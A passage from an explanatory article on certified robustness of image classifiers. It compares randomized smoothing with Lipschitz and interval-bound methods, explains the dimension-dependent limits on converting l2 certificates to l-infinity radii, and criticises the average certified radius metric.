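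Smoothing also has the advantage with transformers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies functions of the input together. Smoothing needs only the network's predictions, so it can be used with transformers, such as Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifier.

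This competition also includes probabilistic methods. The entrant NNV can use conformal prediction on larger networks, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Another entrant, SobolBox, searches for counterexamples by sampling, and its developer describes its "holds" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. A result is therefore not necessarily deterministic just because it comes from a particular tool or competition.

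### Why the ranking depends on the norm

All the smoothing figures above are for the $\ell_2$ norm, which suits Gaussian noise. For an image with $d$ values, an $\ell_2$ radius $R$ guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $R/\sqrt d$, as in the example in the background section. The table converts $\ell_2$ radii to $\ell_\infty$ radii in grey levels out of 255.

| $\ell_2$ radius | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ImageNet (150,528 values) |
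|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 2.0 |

The converted certificates can still be good on small images and at small radii. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* says that converting Gaussian smoothing guarantees has produced state-of-the-art $\ell_\infty$ results. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy of 43% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 implies at least 43% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of two grey levels.

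At eight grey levels, another common test, the required $\ell_2$ radius is 1.74. None of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers had a certified accuracy above 14% at a radius of 1.5, so none can exceed that at 1.74. Around the same time, Huan Zhang and co-workers certified about 33% of CIFAR-10 images at eight grey levels with CROWN-IBP, a deterministic method that trains networks for interval bounds. Interval bounds start from a separate range for each pixel value, so they work in the $\ell_\infty$ norm without conversion.

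Lipschitz networks built for the $\ell_2$ norm also give weak $\ell_\infty$ guarantees when their certificates are converted. LipNeXt's ImageNet certificates at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.14 cover changes of less than a tenth of a grey level when every pixel value can change. Deterministic methods made for the $\ell_\infty$ norm avoid this conversion, but smoothing has no comparable alternative in high dimensions.

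The reason is that small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose smoothing adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to each of $d$ pixel values, and an attacker raises every value by $r$. The average pixel value rises by $r$, but the noise in that average has a standard deviation of only $s/\sqrt d$ because the draws largely cancel. A base network that uses only the average can therefore detect the attack once $r$ is several times $s/\sqrt d$.

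On an ImageNet image with $s=1$ and $r=8/255$, the average moves by about 12 standard deviations of its noise. A base network with its threshold halfway between the two averages would give almost all its votes to one class before the attack and to another class afterwards. A smoothing certificate has to hold for every base network with the observed votes, including this one, so it can't cover the attack even when the vote is nearly unanimous.

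This argument applies to any independent noise with a finite standard deviation, so replacing the Gaussian with another such distribution doesn't help. Three groups proved more general limits in 2020. Aounon Kumar and co-workers showed that with independent, identically distributed noise, the largest certifiable $\ell_\infty$ radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. Avrim Blum and co-workers showed that, for any noise distribution, certifying a fixed $\ell_\infty$ radius requires noise that grows with $\sqrt d$ on nearly every pixel. Greg Yang and co-workers proved a similar limit for methods that use only the vote shares, so avoiding it would require more information about the network.

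Gaussian smoothing would need $\sigma\approx2.6$ to certify an ImageNet prediction against changes of up to four grey levels per pixel, even if the predicted class received 99% of the votes. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, and the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier on unaltered images had already dropped to 44% at $\sigma=1$.

Higher resolution doesn't always reduce the converted $\ell_\infty$ radius, however. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an image has twice as many pixels along each side, smoothing can certify twice the $\ell_2$ radius. The base network averages each block of four pixels, which halves the standard deviation of the noise, so it can tolerate twice as much noise. Since $\sqrt d$ also doubles, the converted $\ell_\infty$ radius stays the same. The construction gives no way to increase that radius, because averaging discards the finer detail.

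Smoothing does better in the $\ell_1$ norm. An $\ell_2$ certificate also covers the $\ell_1$ ball of the same radius, and noise designed for the $\ell_1$ norm gives stronger certificates. Levine and Feizi's exact method reached 51.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_1$ radius of 2. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 78.4% at the same radius and 76.1% at a radius of 3.

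Those higher figures come from a method that replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation, calculates how noise passes through it, and approximates the resulting class probabilities with a standard distribution. The results would be certificates in the usual sense only if a proven bound covered the errors from both approximations. The method's baseline for sampled uniform noise is also weaker, at 43.7% for radius 2, compared with the 47.1% that Levine and Feizi obtained.

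### Average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing reduce the curve of certified accuracy against radius to the area under it, called the average certified radius. This equals the mean certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified inputs and abstentions as zero, so one very large radius can outweigh many small ones.

Chenhao Sun and co-workers argued in 2024 that researchers should stop using this score, because a classifier that always returns the same class can get a high score. On a balanced test set with ten classes, such a classifier is right on 10% of the images, and with 100,000 votes CERTIFY gives each of those a radius of $3.81\sigma$. The average over all images is $0.38\sigma$, or about 1.5 at $\sigma=4$, while Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers all have averages below 0.8.

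The score also rises more with progress on easy images than on hard ones. Raising the correct class's share from 99% to 99.9% adds $0.76\sigma$ to an image's radius. Raising it from 45% to 55% turns a wrong prediction into a correct one but adds only $0.13\sigma$. Sun and co-workers found that training methods with better averages consistently reduced robustness on hard images. They matched the reported progress with strategies such as discarding hard images from training.

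The number of votes can change which classifier scores higher. For example, one classifier might get unanimous votes on half the images and be wrong on the rest, while another is correct on every image with 95% of the votes.

| Votes | Unanimous on half the images | 95% of votes on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.23\sigma$ | $1.44\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $1.91\sigma$ | $1.62\sigma$ |

The classifier that is wrong half the time wins with the larger sample, because only unanimous votes benefit much from more sampling.

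These objections matter less when the classifier stays fixed. Voráček's improvement from 0.50 to 0.61, for instance, comes from changing how radii are calculated from the same network's votes, so neither easy images nor a change in accuracy can distort it. Certified accuracy at several stated radii is much more informative for comparing different classifiers, especially a smoothed classifier with a deterministic one.
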